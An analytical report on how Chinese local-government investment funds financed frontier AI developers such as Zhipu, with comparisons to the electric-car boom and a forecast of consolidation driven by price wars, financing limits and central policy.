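Local funds paid 3,900 million yuan into Zhipu, equal to 89 percent of the 4,403 million it spent on research and development from 2022 to June 2025. They could not have financed that share of the research, because most of their money arrived too late. Only 200 million yuan had arrived before December 2024, and Zhipu had already spent 2,809 million on research by the end of that month. A year later, it had still used only about 58 percent of all the money it had raised.

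A better question is when the company would have run out of cash without the local funds. The accounts allow a rough answer.

1. By the end of November 2024, all other investors had paid in about 3,770 million yuan in cash.
2. From 2022 to 2024 Zhipu lost about 3,180 million, leaving out share-based pay and the charge for redemption rights. About 590 million would have remained.
3. The other investors added about 680 million by May 2025, which makes 1,270 million.
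4. In the first half of 2025 Zhipu lost about 1,750 million on the same measure, or 290 million a month. The money would have lasted a little over four months, until May 2025.

By this estimate, local government money funded Zhipu for roughly the last eight months before its listing. The estimate ignores bank loans, which would have made the money last longer, and equipment purchases, which would have used it up sooner. The accounts can't show whether private investors would have provided the money instead.

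Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture deal value in 2018 to roughly 20 percent in 2023, and in 2024 state-owned capital made up 82 percent of new money going into venture funds. A high state share in a company's 2025 fundraising partly reflects the withdrawal of foreign investors.

Any percentage for the local share of Zhipu's funding needs a date, because the share changed when the company listed. The listing raised HK$4.35 billion, according to RTHK (2026), or about 3.9 billion yuan, as much as all the local funds together had put in. This lowered the local share from 47 to 32 percent. In June 2026 the company planned to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). If it raised the full amount, the local share would fall to about 14 percent.

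### Announced money and received money

DigiTimes reported that Zhipu had raised over 16 billion yuan in about 15 rounds, nearly double the amount in the company's listing documents.

The money in a single round is also easy to misattribute. In March 2025, TechNode (2025) reported that Zhipu had raised over 1 billion yuan from investors that included Hangzhou government-backed firms. The two Hangzhou funds paid 450 million yuan. One of them invested 350 million yuan but has registered capital of 10 billion, so mistaking the fund's size for its investment in Zhipu would overstate the investment by a factor of almost 30.

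In July 2025 Zhipu announced a 1 billion yuan investment from two Shanghai state investors, Pudong Venture Capital Group and Zhangjiang Group. Only a first instalment had arrived by then, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms*. The listing documents show 500 million yuan from the Pudong fund in May and no later funding round before the listing.

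A round number announced at a signing ceremony or a fund's launch is a warning sign that the developer may not have received that amount. Share registers and audited accounts usually give less round figures and the date the money arrived.

### The same yuan at several levels

In February 2025 Haidian's investment company launched a new 10 billion yuan fund, and the district government committed 9.9 billion yuan to it through another state company. A list of Haidian's AI spending that counts both the fund and the commitment shows 19.9 billion yuan, when the total is only 10 billion. Tianjin's 950 million yuan could be counted three times, as capital of the Tianjin fund, as an investment in Zhipu, and as the registered capital of Zhipu's Tianjin subsidiary.

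The remedy is to count money once, when it enters the developer from outside, and to use the higher levels only to identify whose money it was. Wuqing district's companies own about 66 percent of the Tianjin fund, so only about 630 million of its 950 million yuan can be traced to the district. Adjusting each fund this way lowers the local governments' share of Zhipu's pre-listing money from 47 to about 43 percent.

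Classifying a fund by who owns its manager can misstate how much government money it invests. Fortune Capital, whose ultimate controller is a Hunan provincial agency, manages a fund that put about 106 million yuan into Zhipu, but it owns only 4 percent of that fund. A database that labels the manager state-owned would wrongly count nearly all of the 106 million as state money, unless other state bodies are among the remaining partners. Labeling the manager private can cause the opposite error. Legend Capital, a private firm, runs a fund that invested about 50 million yuan in Zhipu, and a partner controlled by the city of Xiamen owns 70 percent of that fund.

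Some early public money may have reached Zhipu through other funds. Haidian's growth funds have backed funds managed by CAS Star and The Jiangmen, both early investors in Zhipu, but more ownership records would be needed to establish whether Haidian's money was in the particular funds that bought the shares. The national pension reserve supplied nearly all of a fund that paid Zhipu 229 million yuan. That is also state money, but it should be counted separately because no local government controls it.

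### Shareholders and controllers

Local governments held 16 percent of Zhipu before its listing and about 15 percent after. The founders and the entities they control, who have agreed to vote together, held 33 percent before the listing, and the largest local fund held 3.9 percent. Eight local governments would have had to act together and win over a large block of private shareholders to outvote the founders. Several of those governments compete for the same companies.

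It is therefore a mistake to call Zhipu state-controlled based on its investor list. An analyst can usually spot this mistake when a report names the state shareholders but omits their percentages or the largest shareholder.

Small stakes can still carry influence. Before the listing, investors held redemption rights that Zhipu would have struggled to pay out, which gave it reason to please any cities that held them. The state also has power that doesn't depend on shares, as regulators showed when they stopped Ant Group's offering. So the size of a government stake doesn't show whether Zhipu is free of the state or whether a city directs its research.

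The special rights ended when Zhipu listed, and existing shareholders can sell from January 2027. By June 2026 the share price had risen to more than ten times the offer price, and the stake the Pudong fund had bought for 500 million yuan was worth over HK$9.5 billion on paper. If the price holds, the fund could sell at a large profit less than two years after it invested. Pudong's officials would then have good reason to look for another developer to back.

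## Testing whether local competition produced more frontier developers

Zhipu had already released several generations of models when cities began to invest heavily in it, so their money did not create the company, though it may have kept Zhipu close to the frontier. In other cases, a city's payment only affects where a developer opens an office. The list of investors can look the same in both situations.

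An analyst therefore has to ask which developers would be missing from the frontier group if provinces, cities and districts had never paid them. The test covers the five to seven Chinese developers that have been within six months of the best public model at some point in the past year. Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek qualify, and StepFun and ByteDance may.

### Setting up the comparison

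How much local funds seem to matter depends on what else the analyst holds fixed when imagining China without them. Chinese start-ups currently have few substitutes for state money. Since January 2025 the United States has barred its investors from backing Chinese AI companies. In April 2026 China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its clearance, according to *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus 2026). If the analyst removes these barriers along with the local funds, foreign investors fill the gap and the local funds look unimportant. The analyst should keep the barriers in place because the question is about local competition.

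The effect of losing local money also depends on whether one developer loses it or all of them do. If only one start-up loses its city's backing, it falls behind its rivals. If every start-up does, some close, and their researchers and chips become available to the others. Local money for weak developers may even have held back the strong ones.

The easiest check is to compare the date of the funding with the date the developer reached the frontier. Money that arrived afterward can't explain how the developer got there, although it may pay for the next model.

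### What government venture funds do to AI companies

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, 2024) traced government money through up to four layers of funds and linked more than 90 percent of it to companies that make goods or provide services. Their data cover 1,863 central and local government funds, which invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023.

That total covers every industry. Between 2000 and 2023, 9,623 AI firms received $184 billion, an average of about $19 million each. Local governments put roughly $550 million into Zhipu alone.

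Fewer than 1 percent of the 1.4 million companies whose registration mentions AI or a related keyword received any government investment. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, mistakenly describes the money as going to 1.4 million AI-related firms. Dividing $184 billion among that many firms would give each about $130,000, far too little for a venture investment.

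Beraja and colleagues compared the government funds with private venture capital and found three differences that bear on the test.

The first is location. Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly, and poorer provinces have a larger share of them than of AI firms. Government money may therefore create AI companies in places that private investors neglect. But the Chinese frontier developers have their headquarters in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where there were already many private investors.

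Government funds also chose weaker companies. At the time of investment, the AI firms that private funds chose had produced on average three times as much software as those that government funds chose. The government-backed firms then grew faster, by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, but the privately backed ones still produced more in total. Growth rates are therefore a poor guide to who reaches the frontier, because a firm that starts smaller can grow faster and still fall further behind. If a government-backed firm goes from 1 product to 6 (500 percent growth) while a privately backed firm goes from 3 to 15 (400 percent), the gap between them widens from 2 products to 9.

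The third difference is timing, since 71 percent of the AI firms that took both kinds of money received the government's first. Private investors were also more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money came through another fund. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors treat the government's choice as a signal, perhaps about which firms suit future policy. If so, a small local stake could have a much larger effect than its size suggests.

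Zhipu doesn't fit this pattern well, because venture firms and technology companies backed it years before the cities' own funds did. It could still appear in such data as a company that took government money first. Only about a fifth of government investments in AI firms were direct, so a company can count as "government first" because a privately managed fund with some state money invested early. Haidian district's money may have reached Zhipu that way.

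The study can't settle whether local competition produced more frontier developers. It measures companies by how many software products they made, so a hospital chatbot and a leading language model could count equally. Its investment data end in mid-2023, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun were founded that year. The study presents its findings as descriptive and states that the returns have not been proven to justify the spending.

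### What happened when cities swapped subsidies for shares

A change in the law offers a better test of cause and effect. China's 2014 amendment to its Budget Law limited local borrowing, and a State Council notice that December stopped local governments from setting their own subsidy rates. Cities that had relied most on subsidies therefore had the most support to replace. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) compares these cities with others from 2009 to 2021. Government venture investment had moved similarly in both groups before the reform, which makes it more likely that the reform caused the gap that appeared afterward.

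Their estimates are easier to read for two cities that are alike except that one used to pay twice as much in subsidies relative to its economy. After the reform, compared with the other city, the heavier subsidizer would have had about:

- 30 percent more government venture deals (2^0.382 = 1.30)
- 28 percent more private venture deals (2^0.351 = 1.28)
- 5 percent fewer new firms (2^−0.080 = 0.95)

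The fall in new firms fits poorly with the claim that local funding increases the number of developers. Cheng and colleagues think government funds select firms more carefully than subsidy offices do and so discourage weak entrants. The firms that entered had somewhat more registered capital, and patents in the affected cities received more citations.

The same result could also occur if subsidies had been drawing firms in, because cutting them would reduce entry even if the new funds had no effect. In that case, subsidies do add entrants, as the claim says. Compute vouchers and rewards for filing a model may also add entrants, though these would mostly be small AI companies.

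The increase in private investment was stronger in cities where private investors had been active before the reform or where the government habitually invested alongside them. After accounting for those two features, the study found no clear effect elsewhere. This fits the geography of Chinese AI, since local funds can add to existing private capital in Beijing or Shanghai but have trouble creating it in a poor province.

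Cheng and colleagues also found that government funds prefer older companies with more registered capital, just as the cities invested in Zhipu late. This need not contradict the finding that government-backed AI firms had produced less software, because an old, well-capitalized company may have written little software.

The study covers all industries. The average city gained about 12,900 new firms a year, so a 5 percent change is about 650 firms, and one additional frontier developer would not be detectable in that number.

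### Funds that never invested

Many guidance funds could not have produced a frontier developer because they never backed any company. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, Wei, Ang and Jia examined 1,849 funds that existed by 2021. Only 26 percent had raised their target amount, and only 34 percent had made any investment.

Their main example is the big-data fund that the city of Guiyang set up in 2016. Guiyang is the capital of Guizhou, whose governor, Chen Min'er, had made big data the province's development strategy. The fund was supposed to draw in 100 to 150 billion yuan. Chen moved to another post in July 2017, and as of 2021 the authors could find no investments by the fund. Guizhou did attract data centres for Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Apple, but it had few local companies that needed big-data services and few start-ups offering them.

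People in the industry gave a further reason in interviews. The best private managers can raise money without the state, and they dislike rules about where to invest. Weaker managers need government money and are then less able to attract other investors. Cheng and colleagues cite a field experiment in which companies, similarly, often resisted state-linked investors because they expected interference. Because of this reluctance among managers and companies, the most promising companies are the least likely to depend on a city.

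The 34 percent figure is probably too low. Wei and colleagues relied mainly on one commercial database, which they acknowledge may miss some investments, whereas Beraja and colleagues added ownership records from the company register. A low national average is also weak evidence about Beijing or Shanghai, where funds had more money and more companies to choose from. The data also end before the boom in language models.

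### The electric car boom

Electric cars are the precedent usually cited for Chinese AI. According to ChinaTalk, about 500 ventures started between 2015 and 2019, drawn by subsidies, tax breaks and easily obtained local production licences. Roughly 400 closed after the support shrank. In 2025 one of the survivors, BYD, sold about 38 percent more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

*China Toughens Up on Producing Fewer, Better Electric Car Makers* (Toh, 2016) reported that the central government was tightening production licences in November 2016 to reduce the number of makers, after billions of dollars in subsidies had drawn a rush of unknown start-ups. The number of registered makers still tripled to nearly 500 over the next few years, according to Gardner Business Media. The market was expected to reach about 1.6 million cars in 2019, an average of about 3,200 per maker, which is too few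 to sustain a mass producer.

In 2019 China's finance ministry halved the subsidy for the longest-range battery cars to 25,000 yuan and raised the minimum range for any subsidy from 150 to 250 kilometres (The Truth About Cars, *Doing the Math Yields More Bad News for China's Auto Industry*, 2019). Factories ran at an average of 53 percent of capacity in 2020. Fortune (2021) reported that Beijing planned to stop provinces from approving new plants if too much of their existing capacity was idle.

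Many of the companies had built cars mainly to collect subsidies. Zhidou sold about 100,000 tiny cars from 2015 to 2017, some with a range of 100 kilometres, and faltered when the subsidy for short-range cars ended in 2018. Byton stopped production before delivering its first car. By 2023 about a hundred makers remained, and the top four had 60 percent of sales, up from 44 percent three years earlier, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Electric Vehicle Bubble Is Starting to Deflate*.

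Counts of brands and companies aren't directly comparable, because one maker can sell several brands. Caixin Global (2024) reported a consultancy's count of 137 brands, which doesn't mean that the number of makers had risen since 2023.

Provinces could also keep weak carmakers alive by steering residents toward local cars. Barwick, Cao and Li (2021), in *Local Protectionism, Market Structure, and Social Welfare*, measured this with registration records for new cars from 2009 to 2011. They compared neighbouring counties on either side of a provincial border, where incomes, tastes and transport costs are similar. Cars from state-owned companies and joint ventures sold far better on their home side of the border, but cars from private companies did not.

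By one estimate, local protection worked like a 31 percent discount on the cars of local state-owned companies and raised those companies' sales at home by 249 percent. It cost consumers 21.9 billion yuan over the three years. Each province was better off protecting its own carmakers whatever the others did, although the country as a whole lost. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains why local officials don't end such a contest by themselves.

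Their data cover the whole car market before the electric boom, but the practice continued. In December 2015, the city of Harbin introduced a subsidy of up to 60 percent for local electric vehicles.

Local support could also save a strong company. The city of Hefei invested about 7 billion yuan in the electric carmaker Nio in 2020, when Nio was close to bankruptcy. *Why China Succeeds* (2026), a study of the country's growth, says the investment contributed to Nio's recovery. Hefei had also put 17.5 billion yuan into the screen maker BOE in 2008, when BOE was in financial distress, and took a majority stake in the memory-chip maker CXMT in 2017. The city lost money on other ventures, so an analyst who looks only at its famous successes will overrate its judgement.

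Nio passes the test better than any AI developer, because the city invested when the company was about to fail and had few other options. Yet Nio was struggling again by 2023, when Abu Dhabi's government bought a stake. BYD, the most successful survivor, was already an established carmaker before the rush of start-ups.

Two things limit what the car industry can show about AI. Much of the subsidy came from the central government, so the 500 ventures reflect more than local competition. Carmakers also need land, a factory and a production licence, which local officials control. A model developer mostly needs chips and researchers, and it can sell access to its model across the country from one office, so a province has less power to protect a weak developer.

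### The hundred-model war

The closest parallel in AI came in 2023, when Chinese companies rushed to build their own versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 percent of the world's total. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent competed with ByteDance, Zhipu, Moonshot, Baichuan, MiniMax and dozens of smaller companies, many with nearly identical products. Chinese commentators called this competition the hundred-model war.

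Few of these companies lasted as developers of leading models. Some raised money at a lower valuation, some changed their business, and others closed. According to Qian, the start-up 01.AI, which had sold its own services to consumers, began building business tools in 2025 that run mainly on DeepSeek's models.

Of the eight companies named above, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are clearly within six months of the frontier today. Even all seven possible members of the frontier group would be about 5 percent of 130. That is only a rough survival rate, because the 130 are models and one company can have several.

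The timing suggests that ChatGPT was the main trigger. Local support for AI dated back to 2017 but had not produced a comparable burst of language models. Qian notes what may have been a state-coordinated influx of developers in mid-2023, but the filing requirement began that year, so companies with existing models would have appeared on the register together anyway. Local rewards may have persuaded some small companies to join the rush.

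Several eventual leaders started before the rush. Alibaba was launching generative AI services in 2022, and Zhipu and MiniMax filed models nearly a year before other start-ups. Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek entered in 2023, but DeepSeek did so without outside investors.

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, called the war a great waste of resources, especially computing power. He had an interest in saying so, since Baidu faced the new competition. But if Li was right, funding for weaker developers took chips that stronger ones could have used, and local support may have slowed some of the companies it was meant to help.

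### Where the frontier developers' money came from

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent paid for their models with profits from shopping, video, games and advertising. Cities may have helped them with land or tax breaks, but companies of that size didn't need a guidance fund to enter AI. Tencent is also only on the edge of the frontier group.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as part of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also founded, which trades using mathematical models. High-Flyer provided all of DeepSeek's funding until 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025 and took its first outside investment about seventeen months later.

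That first round, in June 2026, raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), of which Liang contributed 20 billion. The other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The only exception, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, was the National AI Industry Investment Fund. Zhipu had given its investors redemption rights and a say in choosing directors. DeepSeek could refuse such terms because it had reached the frontier without needing outside money.

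News reports gave a different impression before the round closed. In May, Lazarus wrote that DeepSeek's first outside money came from the Chinese government, with the state's semiconductor fund as the lead investor. The final list of investors also included Tencent, the battery maker CATL, and Liang, who contributed the most. Fortune (2026) confirms that the national AI fund backed the round, but that fund belongs to the central government, so its backing isn't evidence of competition between localities.

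In October DeepSeek was completing a second funding round of about $15 billion, after raising its target twice, according to *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026). *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (Global Times, 2026) lists Tencent and CATL among the largest prospective investors and reports that the company is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Local governments may therefore affect DeepSeek's future computing costs, even though they had no part in its rise.

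The test is difficult only for Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun, which took money from both private and state investors. By a rough estimate from its accounts, Zhipu would have run out of cash around May 2025 without the cities' money, unless others had stepped in. Lazarus lists Moonshot's $700 million round of January 2026 and StepFun's $717 million round among those in which state-backed capital played a central role. State-backed capital can include money from central government funds and state-owned companies, so the local share could be much smaller. An analyst would have to trace each payment, as was done for Zhipu, before drawing a firm conclusion about the other three.

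The wider market gives some idea of how easily the money could have been replaced. Lazarus reports figures from PitchBook, an investment data company, showing that government-linked investors made fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. But the total value of Chinese AI deals was $23.3 billion in 2021 and has been only $10 to 11 billion a year since 2024. The growing number of state deals therefore doesn't mean that AI companies had more money overall.

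PitchBook's deal counts also can't be compared with those of Beraja and colleagues, who found more than 20,000 government investments in AI firms by 2023. Their figure includes indirect investments and investments in any company whose registration mentions AI-related activities.

### Other explanations and the American comparison

China's supply of engineers grew after the central government expanded higher education in 1999. According to *Why China Succeeds*, college places rose from under 1 million in 1998 to more than 7 million in 2008. Zhipu came directly out of Tsinghua University. Growth on this scale could support several strong developers whatever the cities did, although it doesn't explain why some start-ups succeeded and others failed.

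Large companies used their profits to fund other developers as well as their own laboratories. Ant, Meituan and Tencent were early investors in Zhipu, and Tencent later invested in DeepSeek.

Open-weight models make it cheaper to catch up. A company can study a rival's published model, then copy its design or train it further, instead of repeating all the early research. A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, even if the stronger model's weights are secret. Both methods help followers more than leaders. They could explain why several Chinese developers are clustered a few months behind the best American models, a pattern that local subsidies alone would not produce.

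Comparing where developers are located can't fully separate these explanations, because Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou all have strong universities, large technology companies, private investors and rich local governments. A map of successful developers would look much the same whichever of these mattered most.

The United States shows that several frontier developers can arise without city funds. It has no comparable system of city funds buying shares in model developers, yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon are all within six months of the frontier. Google, Meta and Amazon are large companies spending their own profits, much like Alibaba and ByteDance, while Anthropic and OpenAI grew on private investment.

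American states do compete for AI investment, mainly by offering tax breaks to data centres. These can make computing cheaper for the companies that use the data centres, but they don't determine which developers exist. The Constitution's Commerce Clause limits states' ability to discriminate against out-of-state businesses, whereas Barwick and colleagues found that similar Chinese laws had little effect.

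The comparison is weaker for the Chinese start-ups than for the large companies, because American developers can draw on much more private capital. A Chinese start-up that lost its local backers would have had fewer other sources of funding.

### How many developers local money accounts for

An analyst can combine this evidence by estimating, for each developer, the probability that it would not have joined the frontier group without local state money. The percentages below are judgements, with a low and a high case for each developer. They are highest where local money was large, or where the state clearly had a role in a funding round but the local share is unclear.

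| Developer | Main source of early money | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Parent company's profits | 0% | 5% |
| ByteDance | Parent company's profits | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | 0% | 5% |
| MiniMax | Private and state investors | 10% | 30% |
| Moonshot | Private and state investors | 10% | 40% |
| StepFun | Private and state investors | 20% | 60% |
| Zhipu | Venture firms and technology companies, with cities later | 25% | 60% |
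| **Expected number of developers** | | **0.65** | **2.05** |

The probabilities add up to between about one and two, so local money would be expected to account for that many of the seven developers. Without that money, China would probably still have five or six, roughly as many as the West.

Even in the low case, there is about a 50 percent chance that local money accounts for at least one of the seven developers, if their outcomes are independent. They are probably not independent, because all four start-ups depend on the same small pool of private capital, so the chance is somewhat lower. The evidence is therefore compatible with a modest effect, although the case for a large one is weak.

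Where local money did matter, it probably did more to keep existing companies well funded, as with Zhipu, than to attract new ones. Ending rewards for filing models would reduce the number of small AI companies but leave the number of frontier developers almost unchanged. Stopping cities from buying shares in large funding rounds could remove a frontier developer or two, most likely StepFun or Zhipu, unless the central government or a company such as Tencent invested instead.

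## Forecasting whether the number of developers will fall

The five to seven Chinese developers near the frontier compete on price, struggle to get chips and have far less money than their American rivals. Some of them will probably drop out. A usable forecast question is how many Chinese developers will come within six months of the best public model at any time during 2028.

A developer can stop competing at the frontier without closing, as 01.AI did when it turned to building on DeepSeek's models. A forecast should therefore estimate which companies can keep paying to train new frontier models, and bankruptcies are a poor guide to that.

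### Price wars

Involution is clearest in prices. ByteDance can afford to cut prices because advertising pays for its models, but a start-up that sells only access to its model loses its main income when prices fall. Lin writes that the price war after ByteDance's 99 percent cut in May 2024 gutted mid-sized AI companies.

DeepSeek set off another round of price cuts in May 2026 with its permanent 75 percent reduction. By mid-June, according to *AI for less* (Jiang 2026), Xiaomi had cut the price of one model by 99 percent, MiniMax had halved the price of its new M3, Tencent had cut the price of one model by nearly 70 percent, and Alibaba had offered half off its newest system. Bank of America analysts saw only limited gaps in ability between the Chinese models, which leaves price as the main way to win customers.

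DeepSeek soon raised its prices. At the end of June it announced a surcharge for peak hours (Jiang (2026), *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). In August it raised a peak price nearly fivefold, from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens, and charged half that at other hours (Rai (2026), *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the higher prices had not driven customers away.

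None of the leading developers left the field during this price war, and MiniMax, which had halved its price in June, shared the Chinese lead by December. One reason may be that computing power was scarce. A company with no spare chips gains little from cutting its price further to attract more customers.

Low prices still do lasting damage. A typical task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most Chinese frontier models and $2 to $4 on Anthropic's best models, according to ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Open weights add to the pressure on prices because anyone with chips can sell the same model. Stan reports in *China's AI financing gap* (2026) that by November about 20 other providers were charging less than Zhipu for Zhipu's own GLM-5.3 Flash.

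### Spending and income

In September 2026, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* surveyed 13 Chinese companies that it describes as listed, including cloud companies, telecom operators, data-centre operators and two model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax. Rhodium expects spending on AI infrastructure to rise 103 percent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). It estimates that the Chinese build-out is 15 to 20 percent the size of the American one.

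| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | $139 billion | about $800 billion |
| Annual revenue from models | $10.7 billion (seven developers) | over $100 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Free cash flow, 2025 | 170 billion yuan (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu) | $191 billion (five large companies) |
| Free cash flow, first half of 2026 | −16 billion yuan | $14 billion |
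| Main outside finance | shares and bank loans | increasingly bonds |

Free cash flow is the money a company has left after paying for its running costs and investments. It fell steeply in both countries, though the 2025 figures cover a full year and the 2026 figures cover half of one.

News reports repeatedly note that Chinese model revenue covers less than 8 percent of this year's spending (10.7 ÷ 139 = 7.7 percent). The ratio is low in the United States too, where the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone is about 13 percent of spending. The ratio is a weak guide to which developers will last, because most of the spending comes from companies with other businesses, the data centres will serve customers for years, and start-ups such as Moonshot mostly rent their computing.

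Gross profit, the revenue left after the cost of providing the service, is more useful than revenue because it can pay for training. DeepSeek's revenue was running at $1 billion a year by September, and Rhodium estimated its July gross margin at 45 percent, according to ifeng. At that margin, it would make a gross profit of about $450 million a year. Zhipu's revenue was higher, at $1.6 billion a year in August, but its gross margin was only about 26 percent in the first half of the year, which would leave about $420 million. MiniMax's margin was 18 percent.

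Anthropic's revenue was running at about $45 billion a year in the spring, according to Global Neighbours, and Rhodium puts the company's margin at 65 percent. Anthropic's gross profit was therefore about $29 billion a year, or 65 times DeepSeek's.

Chinese developers also pay more for the same computing power. Sellers on a Chinese second-hand site ask nearly $3 million for an Nvidia server that costs about an eighth as much in the United States. Supply abroad is tightening too. Caixin's *观势｜英伟达暂停东南亚供货 AI服务器及数据中心建设失速* (2026) reports that Nvidia has suspended deliveries to South-East Asia. In a leaked transcript of a call with investors, Liang said of DeepSeek, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now".

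Start-ups therefore depend on investors, and how long their money lasts depends on how fast costs grow. Suppose, as an invented example, that staying near the frontier costs $2 billion in 2027 and that the cost triples every year. Ignoring sales, a developer would need a total of $8 billion by the end of 2028 and $26 billion by the end of 2029. A start-up with $5 billion would run out during 2028, while DeepSeek, which has raised more than $20 billion, could continue into 2029. If costs only doubled each year, DeepSeek would last until 2030, but the start-up with $5 billion would still run out in 2028.

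Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, expects that finance will limit Chinese AI more than chips will in the long run. Moody's expects the leading Chinese technology companies to spend $140 to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin Global (2026), whereas Rhodium expects $193 billion in 2027.

### New money and its limits

So far, though, developers have been raising money faster. In the first eight months of 2026, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan from listings and private investors, compared with about 9 billion in all of 2025. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $50 billion over the same months.

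DeepSeek's October round alone raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), twice the company's first target, according to *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reports that the round has closed and that the company could list in Shanghai in early 2027.

The same figures also point to concentration. DeepSeek's 50 billion yuan in June was 28 percent of what the four start-ups had raised by August. With the October round, its share rises to 54 percent (150 of 279 billion), assuming the others raised nothing in between. But the money has not yet given DeepSeek a lead. It has the lowest known score of the main Chinese developers, and investors are betting on its future models.

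Stock markets are a less dependable source of funding. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January, but Shanghai's STAR 50 index of technology companies has fallen 43 percent since late July. Rhodium calculates that investors value Zhipu at 46 times its annual revenue, Moonshot at 50 times and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. These valuations assume very fast growth, and if investors stop expecting it, a start-up has to sell a much larger stake to raise the same sum. Chinese companies have made little use of the bond market so far. DeepSeek closed its funding round while share prices were falling, which suggests that a weak market hurts lesser-known developers first.

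Cities have reasons to keep their own developers in business, because officials don't want a local champion to fail and a city fund that holds shares loses money if it does. Beijing, for example, has gathered Moonshot and Zhipu in a cluster with policy support and $14 billion in funding, according to DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026). But eight local governments put only 3.9 billion yuan into Zhipu before its listing, equal to about 4 percent of DeepSeek's October round. Sums that size can rescue a company, as Hefei rescued Nio, without paying for the models it would need to stay near the frontier.

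Most larger-scale state funding does not go to model developers. Rhodium estimates, according to ifeng, that state funds supply about 25 percent of direct investment in Chinese AI this year and 47 percent of investment in chips and servers. It expects any increase in state funding to favour chips over model developers.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can run a model business at a loss for longer, but the profits that cover the losses are shrinking as Chinese households spend less. In August Alibaba planned to sell HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of new shares to pay for its AI strategy.

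### Beijing's campaign against duplication

The central government could change the forecast if it decided that China had too many developers. Its campaign has so far had these steps:

1. In January 2025 it told local governments to stop using investment funds merely to lure companies from one place to another.
2. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI and computing power.
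3. In August 2025, days after the AI Plus plan appeared, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition". The official told provinces to build on their own strengths. Fortune reports that the agency did not specify which part of the industry it meant, and that it also promised to nurture more "dark horses", probably meaning start-ups like DeepSeek.
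4. In September 2026 the planning agency and the market regulator issued rules for calculating whether a company sells below cost. Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) describes the method, which uses a company's own cost or, failing that, the industry average with some allowance. Ten days later the regulator promised cost investigations and price inspections, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026).
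5. In October 2026 Xi warned against the disorderly expansion of technology sectors. In November a Party newspaper, the Study Times, criticised local governments that had bought land and chips without finding out what customers needed, as Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports.

The pricing rules concern industrial products and don't mention AI models. They would also be hard to apply to AI models, because the full cost per token depends on how many tokens the developer sells. Suppose a developer spends 200 million yuan on training and 0.5 yuan to serve each million tokens. If it sells a billion batches of a million tokens, training adds 0.2 yuan to each batch and the full cost is 0.7 yuan. If it sells ten billion batches, the full cost is 0.52 yuan. A price of 0.6 yuan would be illegal dumping in the first case and profitable in the second, and the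 regulator could not know which case applied until the developer had sold the tokens.

There is little sign that the campaign has reduced the number of developers. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that towns and counties were still competing for data centres in July 2026, a year after Xi's question. AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025 (Yicai Global, *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half*, 2026). The price war of May and June came about nine months after the planning agency's warning, and eased because of a decision by DeepSeek itself. The campaign may have slowed the growth of local spending, but the Study Times probably would not have repeated Xi's complaint if officials had acted on it.

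Officials are also getting mixed signals. The planning agency projects about 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, so a mayor can reasonably keep building despite the warnings. Similarly, the number of electric car makers kept rising after Beijing's early warnings and fell only once the subsidies shrank.

The campaign mainly targets idle data centres, so even if it succeeds, it might not affect the frontier developers. A change of local leaders could affect particular developers more. In November the authorities announced an investigation of Shanghai's Party secretary, who had supported the city's technology industry. They named no companies, but MiniMax is based in Shanghai, and a successor might be more careful with the city's money.

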